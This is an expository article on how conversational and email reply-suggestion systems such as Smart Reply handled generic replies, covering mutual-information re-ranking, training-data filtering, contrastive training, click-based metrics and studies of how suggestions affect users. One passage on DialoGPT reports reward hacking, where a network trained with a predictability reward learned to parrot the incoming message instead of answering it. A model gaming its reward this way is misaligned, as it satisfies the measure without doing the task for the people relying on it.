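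Liu and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings of individual replies. For Twitter conversations, the rank correlation was about 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between two groups of human judges was about 0.95. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) found no correlation between BLEU's ranking of whole systems and people's ranking.

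Li and colleagues had more confidence in BLEU, citing earlier work in which it agreed reasonably well with human judgement. They also used it to choose λ, the weight of the penalty, by searching for the value that scored highest on a separate set of conversations, so the weight also depended on a proxy. The Twitter test favoured the penalty too, because its compilers had chosen the conversations partly for being interesting, and a dull reply shares few words with an interesting one.

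The human evaluation is better evidence. For each of 1,000 Twitter messages, five judges compared the re-ranked reply with the most likely one. Re-ranking won by a modest average of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. The score seems to count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, which would mean that the judges preferred the re-ranked reply 11 percentage points more often than the most likely one.

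But the judges had instructions to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation. Their votes show that the penalty made replies more specific, as intended, but are weaker evidence that people without that instruction would have liked the replies better. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had seven judges rate the overall quality of each re-ranked reply, and the average was 3.84 out of 5. They collected no such ratings for the system without the penalty, so the score has no baseline.

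The examples in the study are mixed. When asked how much time somebody had, the repaired system answered “Not long enough”, while the original answered “I don't know”. To “I'm losing my grip” it replied “I'm the only one in the world”, which is less dull than the original's “I don't know what you are talking about” but not much more helpful. Its suggestions for “How old are you?” included “Twenty-eight” and, less plausibly, “Long”. Because the score depends on how well an answer fits the question, whether or not it is true, a specific suggestion in an email feature can easily be wrong for the user.

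The penalty still allows a common reply when the message makes it much more likely than usual. For example, when a Twitter user wrote a message declaring mutual love, the re-ranked reply was “I love you too, baby”.

### Google's lighter penalty

Google corrected the prototype on the same principle, using “some measure of that response's prior probability”. Kannan and colleagues call the correction in the finished system “light normalization”, which suggests a λ well below 1, but they give no formula or value. If the penalty was weak, the vague-email example suggests that some stock phrases would have stayed at the top of the list.

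Such a penalty is easier to use in Smart Reply because the system chooses only from a list of vetted replies, so even a strong penalty can't make it suggest an ungrammatical sentence. Google could also have estimated each reply's prior probability by counting how often people sent it, without training a separate language model.

Kannan and colleagues show the effect on one message, “Can you join tomorrow's meeting?” The correction moved “Yes!” from tenth place out of the top ten. “Sure, I'll be there” rose from eighth to first, while “Yes, I'll be there” fell from first to fourth. The list became more specific but, if anything, less varied in meaning, since “What time?”, the one reply that did not accept the invitation, also dropped out.

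Smart Reply skipped any reply that repeated the meaning of a higher-ranked one. If the top two suggestions included an acceptance and none of the top three was a refusal, it also searched again among refusals only and put the best one in third place. For this message, the user could choose between “Sure, I'll be there”, “Yes, I can” and an apology for not being able to attend.

Google's user studies had found that people considered suggestions most useful when they were specific to the message and differed in meaning from one another. Kannan and colleagues measured how much the rules for variety added to the click-through rate but published no such figure for the penalty on generic replies, so it is unknown how much the penalty helped users in 2016. In 2017 Google did the opposite and raised the scores of common replies.

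### Changing the choice or changing the training

Li and colleagues trained both networks to maximise likelihood in the usual way and used mutual information only to choose among replies, although the title of their paper suggests a new training objective. They did this partly because it let them try different values of λ without retraining.

In *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) objected that this only re-orders the candidates and doesn't make the network produce informative ones. They also argued that the method doesn't separate informativeness from diversity. A program that alternates between “I don't know” and “I haven't a clue” is diverse but uninformative, while one that always says “I like music”, and never mentions jazz, is informative but not diverse. The train example supports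 this distinction, because the penalty picks one reply that suits the message but doesn't stop the next two from meaning the same thing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) uses the score as a reward during training instead of as a rule for selecting replies. The program generates a reply, calculates its mutual information with the conversation so far, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring replies more probable.

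Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, later tried something similar with a larger and more modern network, trained on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They rewarded the network for replies that made the original message easy to predict. The reward rose steadily, but the network easily settled into repeating the message word for word. A message is easiest to predict from a copy of itself, so copying raises the reward without answering the message. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and it brought back the parroting that Ritter and colleagues had to suppress in 2011.

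Re-ranking is less prone to this failure because it can choose only among replies that are already likely under the ordinary network. Zhang, Sun and colleagues returned to re-ranking with a program that drew 16 candidate replies at random, choosing each word from the ten most likely, and kept the reply that best predicted the message. The judges sometimes preferred its replies even to those of real Reddit users, many of which were erratic or relied on jokes that the judges did not know.

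Li and colleagues had dismissed random sampling in a footnote. They accepted that it would make replies more varied, but thought it better to find the right objective than to “cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it”. Some of their own results support the view that looking for the most likely reply is the wrong objective. On Twitter, greedy choice often misses the most likely reply, but it scored slightly better on BLEU than a wide beam search that comes closer to finding it (4.51 against 4.31).

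Sampling adds noise, but it can also remove the distortion caused by searching for the single most likely string. In the train example, most random draws produce a suitable reply. Whether this works in practice depends on how good the probabilities are, and those from the networks of the time were often poor.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, tested this with programs trained to spot machine-written replies. The first program mistook 4% of replies from greedy choice for human ones, and 38% of replies from fully random sampling. A second program had to tell the machine's replies from human lines picked without regard to the message. Its accuracy was 94% for greedy choice and 64% for random sampling, which suggests that the sampled replies looked human largely because they resembled things people say in other conversations.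 Sampling from only the five most likely words gave results similar to greedy choice. Sampling did much better when researchers returned to the question with stronger models from 2019 onwards.

Galetzka and colleagues agree with those who would change the training. They think rules for picking a reply hide a problem in the training objective, which leads a model to give common words high probability. Wu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. Under either account, a perfectly trained model can still rank a stock phrase first.

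### Removing generic replies from the training data

A competing fix changed the training data but kept the same objective and selection rule. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to apples, 0.25 to oranges, and 0.15 each to blueberries, blackberries and raspberries. A rule that selects the most likely fruit always picks apples. If the engineers remove all the apples from the data and retrain the model, the rule always picks oranges. If they then remove the oranges and retrain it again, the rule picks a berry.

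For conversation, they trained a network on 45.2 million subtitle pairs and had it answer a million messages. They listed every reply it gave more than 100 times, removed the training pairs whose replies were closest in meaning to those on the list (about 8 to 10% of the data), and trained a new network on the rest. Comparing meanings catches rewordings that a list of exact phrases would miss. They repeated this process, and by the eighth network 22.8 million pairs remained.

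Each new network had its own stock phrases:

| Network | Most frequent reply | Times per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | “I don't know what you are talking about” | 145,575 |
| Second | “I'm not in the mood” | 54,227 |
| Third | “I'm not an idiot” | 41,139 |
| Fourth | “I'm not from around here” | 30,378 |

As in the fruit example, when the favourite reply is removed, the next most common one takes its place. Each favourite is less dominant than the last, but fixed phrases still have an advantage after filtering. The fourth network also replied “I'm not from the future” 26,705 times, so a stock phrase need not be sensible.

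Some filtering clearly helped. Human judges preferred the second network's replies to the first's in 62% of comparisons. Later networks gave more concrete answers but were more likely to be confusing or irrelevant. They also predicted real replies less well, with perplexity rising from 33.2 for the first network to 37.2 for the eighth, as expected when the training data no longer contains many of the things people really say.

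Other researchers looked for better ways to decide which replies to remove. An earlier method discarded replies of fewer than five words, which removed about half of the data. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) describes a program that estimates how specific a sentence is. Removing the replies it rated least specific gave better and more informative answers than removing the same number by length.

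Csaky and colleagues needed no such program. For each reply, they measured how widely the messages it answers are spread, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p

where p is the share of the reply's appearances that follow a particular message. A reply that only ever follows one message has an entropy of 0, and one that follows eight messages equally often has an entropy of 3. They removed the pairs whose replies scored above 1, which was about 7% of a collection of everyday conversations. The retrained network did better than the original on 16 of 17 automatic measures. The exception was distinct-1, the measure that Li and colleagues had used to show that their repair worked. The gains were smaller on film and Twitter data, and Csaky and colleagues used no human judges, so the result depends on measures with the weaknesses already described.

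Filtering is cruder than a penalty because a network that has never seen “Thanks” as a reply can't suggest it for any message. A penalty lowers the score of “Thanks” for every message, but the reply can still rank first when an email makes it much more likely than usual. The DialoGPT team filtered only lightly, removing about 1% of the data, and relied on re-ranking for the rest.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky objected to both repairs on the more basic ground that generic replies are sometimes right. People do say “I don't know what you are talking about” when they are confused. The researchers therefore kept all eight networks and trained another program to choose between them for each message, rewarding it when an automatic classifier rated the resulting reply as human-like. The program chose the unfiltered network for 16% of messages, particularly vague ones and those containing many words outside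 the network's vocabulary. In a comparison of 200 messages, people preferred the combined system in 64% of cases and the unfiltered network alone in 28%.

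## 2016–2017: Clicks become the measure, and generic replies return

After Google released Smart Reply to the public, its engineers could count how often many users chose the suggestions and learn from those choices, as Google (2015) had announced. Kourim (2016) reported in *Smart Reply comes to Inbox by Gmail on the web* that, by March 2016, 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on their phones used a suggestion. Strope and Kurzweil (2017) put the share at about 12% in May 2017 in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, which announced a new network for the feature. An early version of that network made suggestions that were too specific, the opposite of the prototype's fault.

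### From an incoming email to three suggestions

The system that Kannan and colleagues describe starts with a filter, since most emails don't call for a short reply. Newsletters and automatic notices need no answer, and open-ended questions or sensitive subjects need a longer one. The filter is a small neural network that estimates the probability that the user will use a phone to answer a message. It uses the words of the message and some facts about the sender, such as whether the user has replied to this person before. The system looks for replies only if the probability is above a threshold, which happens for about 11% of messages. The engineers thought it could make sense to set the threshold slightly too low, because an unused suggestion does the user little harm.

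The threshold affects how successful the feature looks. Suppose suggestions appear on 100 emails and users click one on 20 of them. If the engineers raise the threshold so that suggestions appear on only the 50 easiest emails, users might click one on 15. The conversion rate would rise from 20% to 30%, but people would use the feature less, so the share of mobile replies that use a suggestion, which Kannan and colleagues treat as their most important measure, would fall.

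For messages that pass the filter, the network ranks replies from an approved list. The engineers needed this list because a frequent reply can still be unfit to suggest. Their examples include “your the best!”, “thanks hon!” and “Leave me alone”. They started with a few million of the most frequent sentences in the data, defined about 100 groups by meaning, and gave three to five examples of each. A program then added sentences to the groups if they shared words and phrases with the examples, and proposed new groups for the remaining sentences. Human raters checked whether the replies belonged in their groups.

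The list contains only frequent sentences, so it excludes the most specific replies before the network scores anything. A penalty on common replies can then only change the ranking among replies that are all fairly common.

The groups let the system allow only one suggestion per intent, which is Kannan and colleagues' term for the purpose of a reply, such as accepting or asking for a time. The network strongly favoured acceptances and usually gave low scores to replies like “I can't make it”, so the engineers added the rule that forces a refusal into third place to give the user “a real choice”. They also forced an acceptance into the list when a message produced only refusals. Kannan and colleagues suggest that refusals may score low because acceptances are more common in email and because people who refuse prefer less direct wording. The second explanation resembles the train example, since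 apologies and excuses come in many forms.

These rules came from the engineers' judgement and from user studies, and the click data supported them. Switching off all the variety rules at once lowered the click-through rate by about 7.5% in relative terms, so there is no separate figure for the forced refusal. Kannan and colleagues also report that 45% of the clicks went to the first suggestion, 35% to the second and 20% to the third. They take the third figure as evidence that variety is crucial, but we can't tell from it how many clicks a third acceptance would have received in the same place. The wide range of users' choices is better evidence. On a typical day the system produced 12,900 different suggestions from 376 groups, and people used at least one suggestion from 83% of the groups.

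### Learning to recognise the real reply

Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, replaced the 2015 network mainly to save computing time. The old network processed the message and the candidate replies word by word. In the new design, one network converts the message into a list of numbers, and another converts each reply into a list of the same length. To calculate the score S(message, reply), the program multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results (a dot product). A reply's list doesn't depend on the message, so Google could calculate the lists for all approved replies in advance.

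The training works like a quiz. The program takes a batch of, say, 50 emails together with their real replies. For each email, the network has to pick out the real reply from all 50, and the other 49 are replies that people sent to other emails. The network's scores give each candidate a probability of being the real one:

e<sup>S(message, reply)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>S</sup> over all 50 candidates)

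Training increases the logarithm of the probability given to the real reply.

Bayes' theorem gives the best possible strategy for this quiz. Call the candidates r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and so on. If r<sub>1</sub> is the real reply, the batch consists of one draw from the replies to this message and 49 draws from replies in general, which has the probability

P(r<sub>1</sub> | message) × P(r<sub>2</sub>) × P(r<sub>3</sub>) × …

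If r<sub>2</sub> is the real reply, the probability is

P(r<sub>1</sub>) × P(r<sub>2</sub> | message) × P(r<sub>3</sub>) × …

Dividing both by P(r<sub>1</sub>) × P(r<sub>2</sub>) × P(r<sub>3</sub>) × … leaves one ratio for each candidate, P(reply | message) / P(reply). The chance that a candidate is the real reply is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios in the batch.

As in the example of the ten people who receive an invitation, an objective based on log-probability is highest when the network's probabilities match the true chances. For this to hold in every batch, e<sup>S</sup> has to be proportional to the ratio, so

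S(message, reply) = log P(reply | message) − log P(reply) + a constant for the message

The constant is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the mutual-information score from 2015 with the full penalty, λ = 1. Google's network learned this score, at least approximately, without anybody adding a penalty.

The email about the delayed train shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose a batch contains both “I love you” and “OK, see you at eight”, and one of them is the real reply. “I love you” is three times as likely as “OK, see you at eight” to be the answer to this email, but 125 times as likely to be in the batch as the answer to a different email. The odds are therefore about 42 to 1 that “OK, see you at eight” is the real reply. Because “I love you” is so often a wrong answer, a network has to give it a lower score to do well in the quiz.

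van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, give this derivation for a similar quiz, which they used to train networks on speech, images and text. They point out that the number of wrong answers makes no difference to the ideal score. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove a more rigorous version. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, even one wrong answer per example is enough. Google had about 300 million pairs and a fairly simple network, so it could only approximate this ideal.

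Henderson and colleagues' stated goal was to learn P(reply | message), as in the older system, not to penalize common replies. Calculating this probability exactly would have required adding up the scores of all possible replies for every training email, so they approximated the sum using only the replies in each batch. This introduced the penalty because the wrong answers in a batch appear in proportion to how often people send them. If the program had drawn them evenly from a list of distinct replies, P(reply) in the derivation would have been the same for every candidate, and the score would have been log P(reply | message) plus a constant.

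Their offline test could not reveal this problem. The network had to find the real reply among 99 random ones, and the best version ranked it first 52% of the time. The test repeats the training task with more candidates, so the ideal score for it also includes the full penalty. Henderson and colleagues found that results on this test generally agreed with experiments on users. However, using the test to choose the strength of the penalty would favour the fault they were about to discover.

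### Putting the common replies back

In use, the new network tended to suggest long and overly specific replies. For the message “Did you manage to print the document?” it came up with “It's printed”, “I have printed it” and “Yes, all done”. Henderson and colleagues therefore added a term that raises the score of common replies:

final score = S(message, reply) + α log P(reply)

They took P(reply) from a language model and tuned the number α in experiments with users. With this correction, the suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't".

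The new list is more generic, but it also includes an answer for people who haven't printed the document. The rule for forcing a refusal may have failed on the old list because it required a clearly affirmative reply, such as one starting with “Yes”, among the top two, and “It's printed” means yes without using the word. If this guess is right, the correction helped partly by covering more of what users might want to say.

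Henderson and colleagues judged each version by its conversion rate, which they describe openly as an approximation of quality or usefulness. They report it relative to the 2016 system:

| Version of the new system | Conversion rate | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the correction | 67% | 10% |
| With α log P(reply) | 88% | 10% |
| Better data sampling and more input features | 104% | 10% |
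| Dot-product network alone | 104% | 2% |
| Faster search through the replies | 104% | 1% |

The first three versions used a second, slower network to re-rank the best candidates, which is why removing it saved so much time.

The correction raised the conversion rate by 31% over the previous version, far more than the variety rules had contributed in 2016, though the two tests started from different systems. The next improvement combined a change in how Google sampled the training data, which the paper doesn't explain, with extra inputs such as the subject line. It is impossible to tell which mattered more. Henderson and colleagues give no margins of error, so the final 4% lead over the old system may not mean much, but the saving in time is much more convincing.

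The network still learned only from emails and the replies people had sent, and clicks influenced α. This limits the damage a flawed measure can do. Engineers can adjust this single number to make the suggestions more or less common, but that can't make the network discover, say, a reply that people tap out of guilt.

### Two corrections on one scale

If the network has learned the ideal score, the corrected score (leaving out the constant) is

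log P(reply | message) − log P(reply) + α log P(reply)

which equals

log P(reply | message) − (1 − α) log P(reply)

This is the 2015 penalty with λ = 1 − α, so all of Google's systems have a place on the same scale:

| System | λ |
| --- | --- |
| Prototype | 0 |
| Smart Reply in 2016 | Unpublished, probably a little above 0 |
| New network without the correction | 1 |
| New network with the correction | Unpublished, below 1 |

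In 2016 the engineers added a penalty to a system whose replies were too generic, and in 2017 they reduced the penalty in a system whose replies were too specific. These changes don't contradict each other, since the best value may lie somewhere in between. The clicks are also consistent with users having told Google that they liked specific suggestions, because those users had not compared them with the output of a system at λ = 1. Without the penalty values for both years, nobody can tell whether the suggestions of 2017 were more or less generic than those of 2016.

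The message about the document shows what α does, again with invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability given the message | Prior probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| “Yes, I did” | 4% | 0.4% | 10 |
| “It's printed” | 0.5% | 0.002% | 250 |
| “It's on the second-floor printer” | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 1,000 |

With α = 0, the reply about the second floor ranks first because people hardly ever write it in answer to anything else, even though only one person in 10,000 would send it. “It's printed” ranks first once α reaches about 0.26, and “Yes, I did” once α reaches about 0.61.

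If α is too high, the prototype's fault returns. With the earlier numbers, “I love you” is again the top suggestion for the train email once α exceeds about 0.77, and for the vague email that could be about any of ten topics once α exceeds about 0.30. A single value of α therefore can't suit every message. At 0.65, the system would suggest “Yes, I did” for the printing question and a sensible reply for the train email, but “I love you” for the vague one.

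The relation λ = 1 − α is exact only if both networks capture the true probabilities, the wrong answers in each batch are a fair sample of all replies, and the language model's P(reply) matches how often people send each reply. Google's 2016 correction may also have had a different form. The scale is reliable for the direction of each change but much less reliable for its size.

Similar mathematics applies to systems that recommend products. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (Cheng, 2026) shows that a network trained to predict the next item from a whole catalogue learns the mutual information plus the log of each item's popularity, which corresponds to λ = 0. If training contrasts the right item with others drawn according to popularity, the network learns the mutual information alone. In an experiment with shopping data from Alibaba, keeping popularity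 separate removed 98.6% of the part of the scores that varied with popularity. The change made the model's predictions slightly worse and showed a trade-off between accuracy and how much of the catalogue the system recommends.

Cheng also warns that popularity in such data partly reflects what earlier systems showed people. The same would be true of P(reply) if Google estimated it from emails people wrote after Smart Reply launched.

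Many companies correct for popularity during training instead. In *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method, which subtracts the log-frequency of each item from its score during the quiz. In the ideal case, the network then learns log P(reply | message), as if α were 1. Khrylchenko and colleagues argue that this method still leaves a bias, because it treats the right answer as a random draw when it is always in the batch. Ma and Collins's proof covers essentially the same formula and shows that its best solution is correct. Both can be right, since a bias in individual training steps may matter for a real network that never reaches the best solution. Smart Reply kept α separate, so its engineers could adjust it after training and see how users responded.

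### When a generic reply is the better suggestion

A ratio of 1,000 means that a reply is typical of answers to this message. A click depends on something else, namely whether this user wants to send it. Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Model-Based Simulation for Optimising Smart Reply*, define the goal of a reply system as offering at least one suggestion that conveys what the user wants to say. They estimate the value of a set of suggestions as

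the sum, over possible replies, of P(reply | message) × the similarity between that reply and the closest suggestion

By this measure, a suggestion gets credit for every reply it could replace. "OK, see you at eight" could replace any of the 60 ways of acknowledging the delayed train, which together have a probability of 60%. "I love you" could replace few other replies, and its own probability is 3%. It is still the most likely single reply, so a program that picks the most likely reply would suggest it, and a program that maximises clicks would not.

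"Yes, I did" is also common across all messages, but it covers most of what people who have printed the document would want to say. The reply about the second-floor printer is useless to anyone who printed it at home. A generic reply is a good suggestion when it is a short version of what many users mean, and a bad one when it replaces something more of them would send. Neither prior probability nor mutual information reliably separates these cases, because both score each string separately.

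Microsoft's engineers had the same problem with Skype. Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019), in *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, added the same kind of α term to “suppress very specific responses”. Their training quiz also ran from replies to messages, so the derivation above doesn't apply exactly. They chose α using a separate evaluation set rather than clicks. For their list of suggestions, they took the 100,000 most frequent replies and kept the 30,000 with the highest language-model scores, which favoured common replies before the system processed any message.

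Deb and colleagues then made the suggestions more varied. Their new model generated hundreds of slightly different guesses about what the user might want to say, and each guess counted as a vote for one reply. Human judges found two or more suggestions with the same meaning in about 20% of cases, down from 32%, while the rate of incorrect suggestions barely rose, from 7.76% to 8.00%. In a two-week test on 10% of Skype's users, the click rate rose by 4.71%. Almost all of the gain came from the second and third suggestions, with no significant change in the first. Evidently, a system can get more clicks by covering more of what users might mean, as well as by using common wording.

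The 2017 experiments at Google show that users clicked more when the system took into account how common a reply was. They are weak evidence that people prefer generic replies to well-chosen specific ones, because the specific suggestions in that comparison were often poor. A click also doesn't always mean that the user sent the suggestion unchanged. As Kourim explains, choosing a suggestion in the web version opened a reply that the user could edit before sending, and “Yes, I did” is a good way to start one.

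### What a click leaves out

Suppose a colleague asks whether you see any problems with a plan. Without Smart Reply, you would have written two sentences about the budget. Instead you see “Looks good!” and tap it. The system records a success, but your colleague gets no warning about the budget, and you may regret the reply a week later. Engineers can't count the sentences you didn't write, and somebody who would have typed “Looks good!” anyway leaves the same record as you.

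*I Can’t Reply with That* (2021) criticises the usual practice of measuring success by how many suggestions users select, because this ignores the social context. People interviewed for the study described problems including overly positive replies, which fits the tendency to suggest positive replies that Google's engineers had noticed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) studies later regret, using a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they want. When a platform that has data only on their behaviour increases engagement, they can become happier or less happy, depending on how it changes the content. The model describes people consuming media, often in long sessions, so it fits a single tap on a reply less well, although people can also answer an email too quickly.

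A company could learn something about what people would have written without suggestions by withholding them from a random sample of emails and comparing those replies with the rest. Neither of Google's papers reports such a comparison. Experiments on how suggestions change people's wording came later.

Microsoft used several measures for reply suggestions in Outlook. Ying, Bajaj and colleagues (2021), in *Language Scaling for Universal Suggested Replies Model*, tracked the click-through rate, the share of all replies that used a suggestion, and the average number of characters a click saved. They tested one multilingual model against separate models for five languages, each on 5% of users for two weeks:

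| Language | Click-through rate | Share of replies | Characters saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | +4.20% | +7.71% | −0.91% |
| Portuguese | 0.00% | 0.00% | +3.32% |
| French | −3.51% | −3.14% | +5.08% |
| Italian | −3.62% | −7.59% | +7.03% |
| German | +2.80% | −1.07% | +5.39% |

Only three of these changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: the first two for Spanish and the characters saved for French. The French result barely qualifies (p = 0.0495), and 15 comparisons would produce about one such result by chance. Still, a company that tuned α to save typing would probably choose longer and more specific suggestions than one that tuned it for clicks, because a tap on “Yes” saves three characters while a tap on “Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow” saves more than 40. The recipient's opinion of the reply does not affect any of the three measures.

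Ying and colleagues judged the new model at least as good overall as the old ones, and Microsoft gave it to all Outlook users in the five languages. Training it cost about 65% less than training separate models.

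## 2018–2026: What suggested replies do to the people who write and receive them

Starting in 2018, researchers studied suggested replies without relying on clicks. They compared the suggestions with what people write, asked judges whether they would send the suggestions, and set up conversations in which only some people received suggestions.

### More cheerful than people

In 2018 Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung of Cornell University examined the suggestions in Allo, a Google messaging app that has since closed. *I Can’t Reply with That* reports that they found 43.8% were positive and 3.95% negative. These figures alone don't prove a slant, because people's own messages tend to be positive too.

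In *EnronSR* (2024), Shay, Davidson and Grinberg compared Gmail's suggested replies with the replies people had written to the same emails. They used the mail of 150 employees of the energy company Enron, which became public after legal action by the US government. In May 2022 they created a Gmail account for each employee, resent a sample of the old messages in their original order, and recorded what Gmail suggested. The accounts received 34,626 messages, of which 3,406 had both suggestions and a human reply.

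For those messages, 81.2% of the suggestions were positive, and the human replies were negative twice as often as the suggestions. One employee had answered “I do not want my name in the article”, while Gmail offered “Will do.”, “Thanks, I'll take a look.” and “Looks good to me.” The program that rated the tone had only two labels and counted neutral phrases like “Will do” as positive or negative, so the 81.2% is not comparable with the Allo figure. But two other programs also rated the suggestions as more positive than the human replies. The suggestions leaned positive even though Google had designed Smart Reply to force a refusal into some of its lists.

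The suggestions averaged 3.17 words, while the first sentence of the human replies averaged 10.12. Gmail offered no suggestions for 63.6% of the emails that people had answered, and 60% of the emails with suggestions had no human reply. As a predictor of whether somebody would reply, Gmail's filter was right for 68.0% of emails, whereas a filter that never showed suggestions would have been right for 72.9%. This comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its filter is meant to pick out emails that need a short reply, and an unwanted suggestion does little harm.

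In *I Can’t Reply with That*, Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues used Outlook click logs to analyse 8.3 million suggestions shown in May and June 2019. The suggestions on screen were shorter and more positive than the stock of available replies. The ones users clicked were shorter and more positive still, but by a smaller margin, so the ranking contributed more to this slant than users did. A suggestion's positivity correlated only weakly with its click-through rate (0.084), and a second measure of tone showed no significant correlation. Users did not seem to strongly prefer cheerful replies, though they could click only the ones they were shown.

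### Replies people would not send

Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, who liked suggestions for confirming arrangements and acknowledging information. One had typed out a suitable suggestion by hand to keep “a little bit of autonomy”, which a click log would record as a rejection. Others avoided the suggested refusals because, as one put it, people don't usually say no without giving an explanation. A rule that forces a three-word refusal into the list may therefore add an option that users can't use.

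The researchers then wrote 132 short emails and paired each with an unsuitable reply, such as “That's too bad” in answer to good news from the doctor. Most of the replies came from a commercial email service, some with small edits. They varied the sender (supervisor, coworker, mentor, friend, parent or sibling) and whether the email had a greeting and a closing. In all, 259 crowdworkers gave 9,504 ratings.

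The judges would have sent 35.6% of the replies unchanged to a supervisor and 39.6% to a parent. Because the researchers deliberately chose problematic replies, these percentages don't show how often an email program makes a bad suggestion. The judges changed 70.2% of the replies, adding words to 78.6% of those they changed and removing words from 11.4%. They lengthened impolite replies by an average of 6.9 words. They often added thanks or an apology, and they toned down effusive replies.

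People who click on suggestions favour short replies, while people asked to make a reply appropriate mostly lengthen it. A company can't see this difference in click counts unless it also records what users add before sending. Robertson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a cheerful option could be harmful as well as odd, for instance by nudging somebody to answer “Yes, absolutely” to a request to work at the weekend.

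### Faster and warmer conversations

For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues recruited 219 pairs of crowdworkers to chat online. Each pair had to agree on three ways Amazon's crowdwork site could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw Google's suggested replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

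Participants with suggestions sent 10.2% more messages per minute. A tapped "I agree" counts as a message just as a typed paragraph does, so the higher rate doesn't show that the pairs finished their task sooner. On average, 14.3% of the messages people sent were suggestions.

The experiment also tested how suggestions affect what people think of each other. People who like tapping suggestions may be friendlier, or lazier, than people who don't, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Hohenstein and colleagues instead compared partners who had the feature with partners who did not, and divided the difference in ratings by the difference in how many suggestions the two groups sent. This instrumental-variable estimate assumes that having the feature changed the ratings only through the suggestions people sent, and not by changing what they typed themselves.

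Partners who sent more suggested replies got higher ratings for cooperation (p = 0.018) and affiliation, or warmth (p = 0.007). The estimated cooperation rating rises by about 1.6 points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of messages that were suggested replies, or 15.66 points for a hypothetical change from sending none to sending only suggested replies. The questionnaire had seven items rated from 1 to 7, so the scale ran from 7 to 49 if the researchers added the ratings together. The finding applies to moderate use, because the researchers excluded six pairs who mainly tapped suggestions instead of having a real discussion.

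Suspected use had the opposite association with ratings of the partner. After the chat, participants guessed how often their partner had used suggestions. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and warm and the more domineering they rated the partner. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use. Hohenstein and colleagues say that people are judged more harshly for seeming to use suggestions, but they did not assign suspicion at random. A participant who found a partner curt or unhelpful may have decided afterwards that the replies came from software.

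A second experiment showed 291 pairs either Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were less positive than those with Google's, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.323). Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none (p = 0.58). When the researchers left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences nearly disappeared. The suggestions changed the tone because people sent them, and there was little sign that seeing them changed what people typed.

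An earlier study, *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2019), examined who gets the blame when a conversation fails. Students used either Allo, which suggested replies, or WhatsApp, which did not, to agree with a partner on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner was an actor who never used the suggestions and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. After a failed conversation, students using WhatsApp assigned the partner 83.5% of the responsibility, compared with 64.0% for those using Allo. Students also trusted the partner more on Allo, whether or not the conversation succeeded.

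Part of the difference in blame may come from the questionnaire. Allo users could divide the blame among themselves, their partner and the AI, while WhatsApp users had only two options. The two apps also differed in other ways, and the analysis covered only 98 conversations. In the 2023 experiment, where everybody used the same app, having suggestions did not significantly change how cooperative or warm people found their partner. This makes it less likely that the suggestions caused the extra trust in 2019.

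Outside the laboratory, recipients may care about the effort behind a message. A woman quoted by 9to5Google felt a little sad when she noticed a canned response, because the sender “didn't take the time to write a real response”. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to the AI than to the idea of someone outsourcing personal effort. It also finds that results are more mixed when experiments use live conversations than when they ask people to judge hypothetical messages.

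### Can a suggestion make itself more common?

Suggested replies end up in the same mailboxes as typed ones, so they could influence later versions of the system:

1. Engineers build the list of suggestions from frequent replies. Outlook's, for example, came from the 20,000 most frequent responses.
2. Some users tap a suggestion when they would otherwise have typed something else.
3. When the engineers next collect training data, the tapped reply looks like any other reply.
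4. The phrase now has a higher prior probability, and a higher probability after similar messages.
5. A system that favours common replies gives the phrase a higher score and shows it more often.

A simple model gives an idea of the possible size of the effect. Let s be the share of replies that come from suggestions, and p<sub>0</sub> the share of typed replies that consist of a certain phrase, such as “Sounds good!” Suppose that the phrase is k times as common among tapped suggestions as it was in the latest training data. Its share in the next set of training data is then

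p<sub>next</sub> = (1 − s) p<sub>0</sub> + s k p<sub>now</sub>

With s = 12%, k = 5 and p<sub>0</sub> = 1%, the phrase rises from 1% to 1.48% after one round and 1.77% after two, and settles at 2.2%. It becomes more than twice as common in the data, although people type it no more often. The typed replies stop it from rising further. If people started typing the phrase more often, both p<sub>0</sub> and the final level would rise.

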